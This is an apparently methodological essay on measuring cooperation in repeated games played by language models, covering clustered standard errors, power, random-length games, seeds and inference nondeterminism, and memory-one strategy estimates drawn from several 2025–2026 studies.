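Suppose a model plays 20 games of 50 rounds against one opponent and cooperates in 80% of its 1,000 moves. If the moves were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000), or 1.3 percentage points. But moves in the same game tend to be alike. The within-game correlation, ρ, is the share of all variation that comes from differences between games, as *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) defines it for repeated attempts at the same task. It ranges from 0, when the moves are independent, to 1, when every move in a game is the same.

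To correct the standard error, statisticians use the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of moves per game and ρ is the correlation between moves in the same game. The variance grows by this factor and the standard error by its square root. With 50 moves and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, which raises the standard error from 1.3 to 6.4 points. Dividing the 1,000 moves by the design effect gives the number of independent moves that would give the same precision.

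| Within-game correlation | Design effect | Equivalent independent moves | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 1.3 points |
| 0.2 | 10.8 | 93 | 4.2 points |
| 0.5 | 25.5 | 39 | 6.4 points |
| 1 | 50 | 20 | 8.9 points |

Longer games add very little information, because a game can never count as more than 1/ρ independent moves, where ρ is the correlation between its moves. That is two moves when ρ is 0.5. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same limit when models rated an answer ten times. The correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93, so the ten ratings counted as only 1.1 to 1.8 independent ones. The formula assumes that round 1 is as closely related to round 50 as to round 2. If the effect of an early defection fades, longer games add more information than the formula predicts.

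The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, but data from a similar experiment suggest it is plausible. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had six models play 12,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas, each against a copy of itself. They varied the size of the payoffs, the language of the prompt, and whether the prompt called the player cooperative or selfish. Players cooperated in 59% of moves. If every move had been an independent draw at that rate, a player would have cooperated in all ten rounds about 0.5% of the time. Players actually did so 28.5% of the time, and they never cooperated in another 11.1% of cases.

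Part of this pattern comes from mixing different prompts and models. Han and colleagues' confidence intervals for single models allow a closer estimate. With the original payoffs, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 45% of 4,000 moves, with an interval from 42% to 49%. That implies a standard error of about 1.8 points, compared with 0.8 if moves were independent, which gives a design effect of about 5. For Qwen3 235B with payoffs a tenth as large, the design effect was about 10. Each game had 20 moves, ten by each player, so the correlations between moves in the same game were roughly 0.2 and 0.5. These figures still combine several languages and personas, and the correlation within a single condition is probably lower. Against grim trigger, however, one early defection can decide the rest of the game, so the correlation could be close to 1.

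The correlation can also differ between models within one experiment. In *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026), a study of AI code editing with 13 repetitions per task, the design effect ranged from 2.4 to 12.4 depending on the model and the outcome.

Researchers can calculate the standard error correctly without knowing the correlation if they treat each game's cooperation rate as one observation. With 20 games, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.09, so a standard error of 6.4 points gives an interval from about 67% to 93%.

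Miller's formula for clustered standard errors uses the individual moves. For each pair of moves in the same game, it multiplies their distances from the overall average and adds the product to the variance. With 20 games of equal length, the result is only 2.5% smaller than with the simpler method. The cluster bootstrap is another option. It repeatedly draws whole games at random, with replacement, and measures how much the average changes. The *evalci* library has a function for this. Han and colleagues also used this method and kept both players' moves together, because two players in one game respond to each other and do not count as two observations. If all 20 games have the same cooperation rate, these methods give a standard error of zero, and an exact interval is needed instead.

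### How many games a comparison needs

The power of an experiment is its chance of detecting a difference of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%, with a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none. The number of games needed in each of two conditions is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2 × SD²/gap²,

where SD is the standard deviation between games. This is a special case of a formula from Miller. The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The table shows the number of games per condition for three standard deviations, which correspond to within-game correlations of about 0.2, 0.5 and 1 in the example above.

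| True gap in cooperation | SD of 20 points | SD of 30 points | SD of 40 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 251 | 565 | 1,005 |
| 10 points | 63 | 141 | 251 |
| 20 points | 16 | 35 | 63 |

Detecting a gap half as large takes four times as many games. With 20 games per condition and a standard deviation of 30 points, an experiment can reliably detect only gaps of about 27 points or more. To detect a gap of 4.5 points, the difference between people and the model after a switch, Singh and colleagues would have needed about 700 games per condition.

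A gap smaller than an experiment can reliably detect can still be significant by luck, but a non-significant result is little evidence either way. In the code-editing study, one model's results differed by 27.6 points after one change of wording. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 34.9 points, so it could neither establish nor rule out a 27.6-point effect.

Comparing two models separately against each of the 240 opponents also risks false positives, since about 12 of the 240 tests would be significant at the 5% level by chance even if the models were identical. The *evalci* library offers a standard remedy, the Holm correction, which first compares the smallest p-value with a threshold of 0.05/240. At that threshold, 20 games per condition can reliably detect only gaps of about 43 points or more.

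The average over the whole tournament is much more precise. Miller's full formula was written for tests in which a model answers each question several times. Here, opponents take the place of questions and games take the place of repeated answers. The standard error of the difference between two models is

√((ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K)/n),

where n is the number of opponents, K is the number of games against each, and σ is the standard deviation between games against the same opponent. The true gap between the two models also varies from one opponent to another, and ω is the standard deviation of that gap. The table shows the smallest gap detectable with 80% power, assuming that σ is 30 points and ω is 14.

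| Games per opponent | For these 240 opponents only | For opponents of this kind in general |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.7 points | 8.1 points |
| 5 | 3.4 points | 4.3 points |
| 20 | 1.7 points | 3.1 points |
| 100 | 0.8 points | 2.6 points |

The first column treats the 240 strategies as a fixed list, so ω drops out of the formula, while the second treats them as a sample from a larger population. NIST, the US standards agency, draws the same distinction for tests of AI systems in its 2026 *New Report*, and notes that two models can differ significantly on a fixed set of questions but not on questions of that kind in general. In the second column, going from 20 to 100 games per opponent makes little difference. Adding new opponents would help more, provided they were not just variants of existing ones, as many of the classical strategies are.

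Researchers often base the number of games on cost. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) used 50 repetitions for single-round games but only 20 for ten-round games, to balance cost against reliability. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) used ten games per condition. *The Energy Society* (2026), a simulation of AI agents that must cooperate to survive, used five runs per setting and tells readers to interpret small differences cautiously.

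Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, instead looked for the point at which more repetitions stopped helping. They paired ten small and medium-sized models in five games, including chicken and the stag hunt but not the prisoner's dilemma. The share of comparisons in which they could detect a difference levelled off at about 150 repetitions, and they ran 300 to be safe. For ordinary question-and-answer tests, they cite earlier findings that about five repetitions make estimates much more stable. Their games had a single round, so these numbers do not account for correlation between rounds.

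Several hundred games per condition can be affordable. Han and colleagues paid between $3.68 and $67 per model for 2,000 ten-round games. Fifty-round games cost more per move because each prompt contains a longer history. Models that reason at length before answering cost even more.

### How long the randomly ending games last

With a 5% chance of stopping after each round, the probability that a game lasts exactly n rounds is 0.05 × 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. The average length is 1/0.05 = 20 rounds, and the standard deviation is √0.95/0.05 = 19.5 rounds. Half of games end within 14 rounds and 23% within five, while 8% last 50 rounds or more.

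The games in the tournament therefore differed in expected length as well as in how they ended, with 50 rounds under one ending and an average of 20 under the other. If the models had cooperated more under one ending, either the ending or the length could have been the cause. Dal Bó avoided this problem by matching the expected lengths. Singh and colleagues would have needed a 2% chance of stopping to match their 50-round games.

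Varying lengths also make total scores very noisy. Two players who always cooperate each earn 150 points in a 50-round game. Under the 5% rule, they each earn 60 points on average, with a standard deviation of 58, so their average over 20 games has a standard error of 13 points. If two models each played 20 such games with separately drawn lengths, the difference between their average totals would have a standard error of 18 points, nearly half of the 40-point gap between constant mutual cooperation and constant mutual defection.

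Dividing each total by the number of rounds solves the problem only for players who do the same thing in every round. The constant cooperators, for example, then earn 3 points a round in every game.

### One player with three cooperation rates

A player who cooperates for the first five rounds of every game and then always defects has a cooperation rate of 5/50 = 10% in a 50-round game.

In the randomly ending games, the player cooperates in round 1 of every game and in rounds 2 to 5 if the game reaches them. The expected number of cooperative moves is 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + 0.95⁴ = 4.52 per game. Dividing by the average length of 20 rounds gives 23%, the cooperation rate a researcher would find by pooling the rounds of many games.

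Calculating a rate for each game and then averaging the rates would give 48%. The 23% of games that end within five rounds all have a rate of 100%, and each counts as much as a game of 60 rounds. A longer game of n rounds has a rate of 5/n, and these games contribute the other 25 percentage points.

| Ending and method | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|
| 50 rounds | 10% |
| Random ending, rounds pooled | 23% |
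| Random ending, each game averaged first | 48% |

The player follows the same rule throughout, but someone who compared the first figure with the last might conclude that random endings make players cooperate far more. Although the player makes no random choices, the results would also vary by chance with only 20 games. The standard error would be about 5 points for the pooled rate and 8 for the average over games.

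Comparing the same early rounds under both endings removes the difference. In rounds 1 to 5, this player cooperates 100% of the time whether the game has a fixed or a random ending. Dal Bó compared first rounds for a similar reason. Later rounds can also be compared one at a time, using only the games still running. This introduces no bias, because the random stop does not depend on how anyone has played, but few games last long. Of 20 games with a random ending, about 13 reach round 10, 7 or 8 reach round 20, and one or two reach round 50. If a graph of cooperation by round combined both of Singh and colleagues' endings, the data for its later rounds would therefore come mostly from fixed-length games.

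Playing in blocks of rounds, as in one of Fréchette and Yuksel's rules, also gives complete data for the early rounds, but it may lower cooperation somewhat.

When comparing models, it helps to draw the game lengths once and use them in every condition, as Axelrod did in his second tournament. If Singh and colleagues' seeds controlled the lengths and they used the same 20 seeds for every pairing, they did this too, without mentioning it. An experimenter can avoid relying on a few unrepresentative draws by spreading the lengths evenly over the distribution, taking the 2.5th percentile, the 7.5th and so on up to the 97.5th. For a 5% chance of stopping, this gives 20 games of 1 to 72 rounds, with an average of 19.6.

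Averaging over rounds or over games can be the right choice, but readers need to know which was used. The pooled rate is the share of all moves that are cooperative, while the average over games describes what an opponent can expect in a typical game. Han and colleagues state that they calculate a rate for each player in each game and then average those rates. All their games lasted ten rounds, so pooling the moves would have given the same answer. When games end randomly, the choice can more than double the result, as it does here, and Singh and colleagues do not say which average they used.

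## What a seed fixes and what it leaves to chance: a 2026 study of 3,950 group games

Singh and colleagues did not say what their 20 seeds controlled. In October 2026, Trung-Kiet Huynh and colleagues reported in *Cooperation Without Adaptation* what their own seeds controlled and how often repeated games came out the same.

### The collective-risk game

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player privately puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool, and then everyone sees all six contributions. If the pool holds at least 120 units after round 10, the players keep whatever they have not contributed. If it holds less, there is a single lottery for the whole group. All six players lose their remaining money with probability p and keep it otherwise.

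If the players split the target equally, each pays 20 units, or 2 per round, and keeps the other 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each player can expect 40(1 − p). A group therefore earns most by contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and by reaching exactly 120 when p is above 1/2.

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five companies: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, xAI's Grok 4.20 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. In some games, six copies of one model played together at 11 values of p from 0 to 1. In others, one model played with five partners that followed fixed rules, or copies of two models filled the six seats. The study ran ten games in every condition, for a total of 3,950 games and 187,000 moves by models.

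All the models except Grok 4.20 contributed about 20 units at every positive risk level, whether or not the target was worth reaching. Grok 4.20 contributed between 29 and 40. Every model except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed when the risk was zero and contributing could only lose them money.

### Ten games, 5.5 different records

Most of the games used a temperature of 0.7. Each request to a model carried a seed calculated from the game, the seat and the round. Huynh and colleagues also ran games at temperature zero, with p at 0.1 and 0.9. They counted the distinct records in each set of ten games, treating two games as the same only if all six seats made the same ten moves. Fully deterministic models would produce one record per set. The sets averaged 5.5 distinct records at temperature zero and 6.6 at 0.7.

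Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite lowers both averages because only one of its 120 seats departed from the equal split at each temperature. The other four models averaged 6.5 records at temperature zero and 7.9 at 0.7.

Even so, most individual moves may have varied very little between games. If each of the 60 moves in a record had an independent 1% chance of departing from the model's usual move, about 45% of games would contain at least one departure, and ten games would give about 5.5 distinct records. In a real game, a departure also enters the history shown to all six players, so it can change later moves.

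The prompt also affected the count. At temperature 0.7, the average ranged from 4.6 to 8.2 with other prompts, so one rewording made the games more alike than temperature zero did.

### How a seed picks a move

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, explain how a model chooses a token. The model first calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

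pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature. If there are only two possible tokens and the first scores 1 higher than the second, the first has a probability of 73% at temperature 1 and 81% at 0.7. As the temperature approaches zero, its probability approaches 100%.

The server then draws a number between 0 and 1 from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm that turns a seed into a fixed sequence of random-looking numbers. Suppose a model contributes 2 with probability 70%, 4 with probability 20% and 0 with probability 10%. A number below 0.7 then gives a contribution of 2, a number between 0.7 and 0.9 gives 4, and a higher number gives 0.

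The same seed will produce 0.65 again. But if the probability of contributing 2 has fallen to 64%, the model now contributes 4. The seed fixes the random number but not the probabilities. According to Hydari and Iqbal, a run is repeatable only if the model's weights, the prompt, the sampling method, the state of the random number generator and the numerical environment are all the same.

At temperature zero, the server takes the token with the highest score, so the seed has no effect. The differences between the temperature-zero games must therefore come from the scores.

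### Why the scores change

Horace He traced the cause in Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch partly determines how the software divides each long sum. The scores for one request therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server.

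He found that one row of numbers gave a different result when he processed it alone than when he processed it with 2,047 others. When he repeated the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times, however, the results were identical to the last digit. This showed that the problem does not come from parallel processors finishing their work in an unpredictable order, which many engineers had blamed.

He also asked Qwen3-235B, the same version Huynh and colleagues tested, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth. Then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

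A small change in a model's scores matters only when its choice of token is uncertain. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same prompts 50 times alongside varying other requests and recorded the token probabilities. The probabilities changed most when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all when they were near 0 or 1. The pattern was similar for four models from different companies and on four kinds of chip.

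The scores themselves varied about equally everywhere, but softmax turns equal changes in score into unequal changes in probability. With two tokens, the first has probability 1/(1 + e⁻ᵈ), where d is its lead in score. Raising d by 0.1 moves a probability of 50% to 52.5%, but a probability of 99% only to 99.1%.

The effect on a game depends on the temperature. At zero, the move changes only if the two best tokens are almost tied, so a model that favours one move by 80% to 20% will keep choosing it. At temperature 0.7 with a fixed seed, a shift of two percentage points between two moves changes the move for about 2% of random numbers. That is enough to prevent an exact repeat of a long game, but it adds very little noise to an average, where the noise comes mostly from sampling. It could still bias a comparison if the server were busy during one condition and quiet during another. Alternating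 the conditions, instead of running one after the other, guards against this.

### Servers that give the same answer every time

The remedy is batch invariance, which means adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of He's Feynman answers were identical. Batch invariance also slows generation. A smaller Qwen model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts on the ordinary server, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with an improved one.

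LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic mode slows SGLang, a program for running open models, by 34% on average. When SGLang's developers sent the same prompts 50 times in varying batches, the ordinary mode produced up to 18 different outputs for one prompt, while the deterministic mode always produced one. SGLang also accepts a separate seed for each request, so answers sampled at temperatures above zero can be repeated too. vLLM, another popular program, has a similar mode in beta, described in *Batch Invariance*. For experiments that do not need a server, vLLM can instead make the scheduling of requests deterministic.

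Fixing the order of additions is not always enough. *Vosti* (2026) points out that the server's scheduler and its store of earlier calculations must also behave consistently, because they determine what goes into each calculation. Even a batch-invariant server may give different results after its hardware or software version changes.

Commercial providers have little incentive to offer repeatable answers. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a test in which one request that needed a repeatable answer forced its whole batch of 11 through slower calculations and cut the server's output by 56%. The paper proposes running everything at full speed and then checking only the requests that need to be repeatable. This suits a provider with few such requests, but *CoRun* (2026) found it slower than ordinary batch invariance when every request has to be repeatable, as in an experiment.

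### What an experimenter can fix

The program that runs the games is under the experimenter's control, wherever the model is.

| Source of chance | Model on the experimenter's own server | Hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Moves of random opponents | Seed | Seed |
| Ending of the game and any lottery | Seed | Seed |
| Seat order and labels for the moves | Seed | Seed |
| The model's token draws | Seed | The service may accept a seed without guaranteeing the result |
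| Rounding in the scores | Batch-invariant serving | No control |
| Model version, software and hardware | Keep unchanged | At best, a choice of model version |

Giving each of these draws its own seed is safer. Generous tit-for-tat draws a random number only after a defection, so if the same generator also decided when the game ends, one extra defection by the model would shift every later number and change the length of the game. Deriving each seed from the game, the player and the round, as Huynh and colleagues did for the models' replies, avoids this. It also gives the six seats different random numbers. If they shared one seed, players with nearly identical prompts would tend to make the same move.

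### Reproducing a record and replicating a result

The hosted service in this study accepted seeds but did not return identical text when a seed was reused, so no one can reproduce the games move for move. Huynh and colleagues therefore describe replaying a condition as a new sample of the same design. Such a replay can still replicate a result if the new games lead to the same conclusion. The researchers say they will publish every recorded game, and their analysis code uses fixed seeds, so others will be able to reproduce the calculations exactly.

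Most of the results replicated. The table gives the average contribution per player, combining games with p at 0.1 and 0.9, and each entry covers 20 games.

| Model | Temperature 0.7 | Temperature 0.7, second run | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 | 21.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.9 | 19.9 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.4 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
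| Grok 4.20 | 35.1 | 35.6 | 35.1 |

In the first run at temperature 0.7, Grok 4.20 contributed 6.2 units more at 90% risk than at 10% risk (p-value 0.009). The rise was 6.1 units at temperature zero but only 1.9 in the second run at 0.7 (p-value 0.44), so Huynh and colleagues do not treat it as a stable response to risk. The second run does not refute such a response, however. The p-values imply a standard error of about 2.4 units for each rise, so the two runs at 0.7 differ by only 1.3 standard errors of the difference. Better evidence against a response to risk is that Grok 4.20 contributed 37.4 units when there was no risk. Lowering the temperature to zero did not make this model's games noticeably less variable, since the standard error was about as large as at 0.7.

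The same contrast between stable averages and unstable answers appears in ordinary tests. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) gave several models the same general-knowledge test ten times. At temperature 0.7, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 63.4% on average, with a standard deviation of only 0.4 percentage points between runs. But it gave the same answer in at least nine of the ten runs for only 62% of the questions. Averaging over many questions cancels most of the noise, but averaging over ten games cancels much less, especially if an early move can decide the rest of a game.

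### Identical games still count

If seven of ten games have the same record, they still count as seven results because each game was a separate draw, like a coin toss. If a model cooperates throughout nine games and in half the rounds of a tenth, its average cooperation rate is 95%. Removing the duplicates would leave one game of each kind and lower the average to 75%.

The games have to be separate draws. On a batch-invariant server, ten games are copies of one observation if they share the same seeds and opponent moves, or if they run at temperature zero against a deterministic opponent. A hosted service could also reuse stored answers without telling its customers, which is partly why Pinhanez and colleagues avoided commercial models.

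Ten identical games do not prove that a model is deterministic. A model that departed from its usual record in 26% of games would still produce ten identical records about 5% of the time. When all ten games match, the bootstrap interval has zero width, and Huynh and colleagues warn against reading this as evidence of deterministic behaviour.

### Temperature zero or the setting people use

At temperature zero, a model picks the most likely token at each step, which does not always lead to its most likely move, although some researchers regard the resulting answer as what the model "really" does with the randomness removed. Suppose a model explains itself before it moves. It opens 40% of its replies with a remark about risk and then always defects. It opens another 30% with a remark about fairness and the last 30% with one about trust, and in both cases it then cooperates. The model cooperates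 60% of the time, but at temperature zero it always opens with the remark about risk and defects.

Temperature zero can also hide rare moves. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed exactly an equal share of the target in 75% of seats in the first run at temperature 0.7, 84% in the second, and 92% at temperature zero. One player's deviation can decide the outcome. If five players contribute exactly 20 and the sixth skips a single payment of 2, the pool ends at 118 and the whole group faces the lottery.

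Temperature zero is still useful for several reasons. On a batch-invariant server, one game shows everything a model will do at that setting against a given deterministic opponent, so the money saved on repeats can pay for more opponents or more wordings of the prompt. Running at zero also shows whether a finding depends on sampling. Some applications run at zero, so it is the right setting for testing them.

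An experiment meant to show how a model will behave in use should use the same temperature as the model's users, with enough games to estimate how often each move occurs. Huynh and colleagues ran their main games at 0.7 and a smaller set at zero as a check. This is a reasonable compromise, although they do not explain why they chose 0.7.

### Ten unlucky lottery draws

Seeding fixed the lottery draws as intended, but it also skewed the results. The program drew one number between 0 and 1 for each of the ten repetitions and used the same ten numbers in every condition. A group that missed the target lost everything if its number was below p. All ten numbers were below 0.47, which has a chance of about 1 in 2,000, so every group that missed the target with p at 0.5 or more lost its money. In the games between copies of one model, 143 groups missed the target and 96 of them lost everything,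 compared with 69 expected.

Running more conditions would not have helped, because all 3,950 games used the same ten numbers. Reusing draws can make comparisons between models fairer, but here it would have put the models that missed the target most often at a disadvantage. Qwen3-235B accounted for 108 of the 143 misses, mostly because it contributed 2 in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last.

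Huynh and colleagues solved this by ignoring the draws and scoring each game by its expected payoff. A player who contributes x units to a pool that falls short scores (1 − p)(40 − x). With p at 0.5, Qwen3-235B contributed 18.6 units on average and missed the target in all ten games, so its average score was 0.5 × 21.4 = 10.7 units. Its actual payoff was zero in every game. Even with a fresh draw for each game, the average payoff over ten such games would have had a standard error of 3.4 units from the lottery alone.

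This replacement introduces no bias, because the models never saw the lottery's result and could not react to it. It would not work if a random payoff appeared in the history during the game, because later moves might depend on it. The experimenter would then have to play more games to average over the payoff's effect.

The same idea can remove the noise that a random ending adds. If a game has a 5% chance of stopping after each round, round n takes place with probability 0.95ⁿ⁻¹. An experimenter can play every game for 100 rounds, multiply the payoff in each round by that probability and add the results. For two players who always cooperate, this gives 99.4% of the expected total, with no variation from the length of the game. But it takes 100 rounds per game instead of an average of 20, so it is worthwhile only if differences in length cause most of the noise.

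### Resampling whole games

Using expected payoffs removes the noise of the lottery but not the variation in how the models play. To measure that variation, Huynh and colleagues used a bootstrap that resamples whole games, because treating the six players in a game as independent could make the standard error up to 2.4 times too small (the square root of 6). For games between copies of one model, they resampled each risk level separately and then combined the levels, so that no level gained or lost weight by chance. For the other games, they pooled the risk levels before resampling.

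The study compared pairs of conditions using a permutation test, which also treats each game as a single unit. The test shuffles the condition labels among the games 5,000 times and counts how often the shuffled difference is at least as large as the real one.

No resampling method could have corrected for the lottery draws. For Qwen3-235B with p = 0.5, all ten actual payoffs were zero, so every resample would also have averaged zero. The bootstrap interval would have been 0 to 0, although the expected payoff was 10.7.

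## Measuring probabilistic strategies: five language models asked how they would play

Resampling shows how much a model's results vary from game to game, but it requires running the games, and each game covers only the situations that arise in it. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, instead asked each model what it would do after every possible outcome of the previous round and estimated its strategy from the answers. They could then use two models' strategies to calculate how the models would score against each other.

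### Fifty answers to each of five questions

Pal and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Llama 3.3 70B. Their prompt described a prisoner's dilemma over "several rounds", with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and moves called L and R. They then either told the model it was the first round or gave it both players' moves in the previous round, and asked for a single letter. This made five questions, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. They put each question to each model 50 times in separate requests.

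The answers give a memory-one strategy, which depends only on the previous round. It consists of a probability of cooperating on the opening move and one after each of CC, CD, DC and DD, where the first letter is the player's own last move and the second is the opponent's. The last four probabilities are (1, 0, 1, 0) for tit-for-tat and (1, 0.1, 1, 0.1) for generous tit-for-tat with 10% forgiveness. The table shows how many times out of 50 each model cooperated.

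| Model | Opening | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Closest known strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41 | 50 | 0 | 1 | 21 | Win-stay, lose-shift |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Grim trigger |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 27 | 50 | Forgiver |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 50 | 13 | 49 | 28 | Generous tit-for-tat |

Forgiver defects only after a round in which it cooperated and the other player defected. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after earning 5 or 3 points and changes it after earning 1 or 0, so it differs from grim trigger only after mutual defection. The labels are approximate. In another treatment, Gemini again cooperated in 21 of 50 answers after mutual defection, but Pal and colleagues labelled that strategy grim trigger.

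In a single-round control experiment, Claude, GPT-4o and GPT-5 never cooperated, so their cooperation in the first table depended on the game being repeated. Gemini cooperated 8 times out of 50. Llama cooperated all 50 times, even though the prompt said there would be no further interaction.

### Calculating payoffs without playing

When two memory-one strategies play each other, the outcome of one round determines the probabilities of the four possible outcomes of the next, so the game is a Markov chain with four states. After CD, the first player cooperates with its probability for CD. The second player sees the same round as DC, so it cooperates with its probability for DC. The product of these two probabilities is the probability that the next round is CC.

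Take generous tit-for-tat with 10% forgiveness against a random player that cooperates half the time. These are the probabilities of moving from one outcome to the next:

| Last round | Next is CC | Next is CD | Next is DC | Next is DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| CD | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| DC | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| DD | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Generous tit-for-tat opens with cooperation, so the first round is CC or CD with equal probability, and it earns 1.5 points on average. In every later round, the probabilities of CC, CD, DC and DD are 0.275, 0.275, 0.225 and 0.225. It therefore cooperates in 55% of these rounds and earns an average of 0.275 × 3 + 0.275 × 0 + 0.225 × 5 + 0.225 × 1 = 2.175 points a round.

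The same method works for any pair. Let v be the row of probabilities for the first round, M the table above and g the column of payoffs (3, 0, 5, 1). The expected payoff in round t is vMᵗ⁻¹g. For a fixed horizon, the expected total is the sum of these terms, here 1.5 + 49 × 2.175 = 108.1 points over 50 rounds, or 2.16 a round. Under random stopping with continuation probability δ, each term also has a weight of δᵗ⁻¹, and the infinite sum simplifies to

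v(I − δM)⁻¹g,

where I is the identity matrix. With δ at 0.95, the total is 42.8 points over an expected 20 rounds, or 2.14 a round.

Individual games vary widely around these averages. Over 50 rounds, the cooperation rate of generous tit-for-tat has a standard deviation of 7.0 percentage points, and its payoff per round has a standard deviation of 0.16 points. In about 95% of games, the cooperation rate is between 42% and 70% and the payoff per round is between 1.85 and 2.48 points. A simulation would need about 260 games to reduce the standard error of the payoff to 0.01, whereas the calculation gives the average directly.

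In this example, treating the rounds as independent overestimates the spread, giving 0.27 instead of 0.16. When the random player cooperates, generous tit-for-tat earns more in that round. It then cooperates in the next round, where it earns less on average than it would by defecting, so good and bad rounds partly cancel out.

Pal and colleagues estimated each probability from 50 answers, so the payoffs calculated from them are also estimates. Against GPT-4o's grim trigger, with a 1% chance of stopping after each round, Gemini's estimated strategy earns 2.59 points a round. Most of the shortfall from 3 points comes from Gemini's chance of defecting in the first round, because grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection. The 95% interval for Gemini's probability of cooperating in the first round runs from 69% to 90%, and that uncertainty alone means the payoff could be anywhere from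 2.30 to 2.77. Pal and colleagues also ranked the five strategies in calculated tournaments. In the one based on the first table, GPT-5 beat Claude by 14.9793 points to 14.9792, a difference too small to establish from 50 answers per question.

### Equilibrium, partner and rival strategies

A strategy is a Nash equilibrium if no opponent can earn more against it than it earns against a copy of itself. For a memory-one strategy, it is enough to check the 32 deterministic memory-one opponents, one for each way of answering the five questions with a definite move. Pal and colleagues call an equilibrium strategy a partner if it also cooperates fully with its copy. A rival, such as always defect, never earns less than its opponent.

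In an infinitely long game, all five strategies in the first table are partners. With a 1% chance of stopping after each round, only GPT-4o's and Llama's remain equilibria, though a strategy can fail by a very small margin. In the infinite game, an opponent who always defects against Claude's strategy, Forgiver, earns 5, 1, 5, 1 and so on, which averages exactly 3, the same as cooperating. A chance of stopping gives the early 5 more weight, so defecting earns 3.01 a round when the chance is 1%. At 50%, defecting earns 3.67, which makes Forgiver easy to exploit.

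The classification also depends on treating 50 cooperative answers out of 50 as a probability of exactly 1. If GPT-4o cooperated 99% of the time after mutual cooperation, it would still have a 61% chance of giving 50 cooperative answers out of 50. But two such players would earn only 1.68 points a round when the game has a 1% chance of ending after each round, so GPT-4o's strategy would not be a partner.

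### Changing the game

Pal and colleagues next told the models that the interaction had a 1%, 10%, 20% or 50% chance of ending after each round. Claude's answers did not change. Llama had cooperated 49 times out of 50 after exploiting its opponent when the prompt mentioned no probability, but it never did so once a probability was given, and its answers were almost the same at all four values. GPT-5 became less forgiving as the probability rose, and Gemini opened with cooperation less often. In Akata and colleagues' earlier experiments, GPT-4 had defected in every round once the prompt gave even a small stopping probability.

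In the paper's supplement, the numbers for Gemini and GPT-4o in the table of raw counts do not match those in the table of estimated strategies. The estimated strategies are converted here to counts out of 50.

| Stopping probability | Gemini, opening: counts | Gemini, opening: strategies | GPT-4o, after DD: counts | GPT-4o, after DD: strategies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 49 | 49 | 17 | 41 |
| 10% | 45 | 37 | 17 | 13 |
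| 20% | 30 | 25 | 30 | 27 |
| 50% | 10 | 23 | 13 | 28 |

The gap between 17 and 41 is more than five standard errors, so chance cannot explain it if both are samples of 50 from the same model under the same conditions. One set may be an error, or the two may come from batches of requests made at different times, in which case 50 answers collected together understate how much a model's behaviour varies. Gemini's decline appears in both sets, so it is the more reliable finding. GPT-4o's answers follow no consistent pattern in either set.

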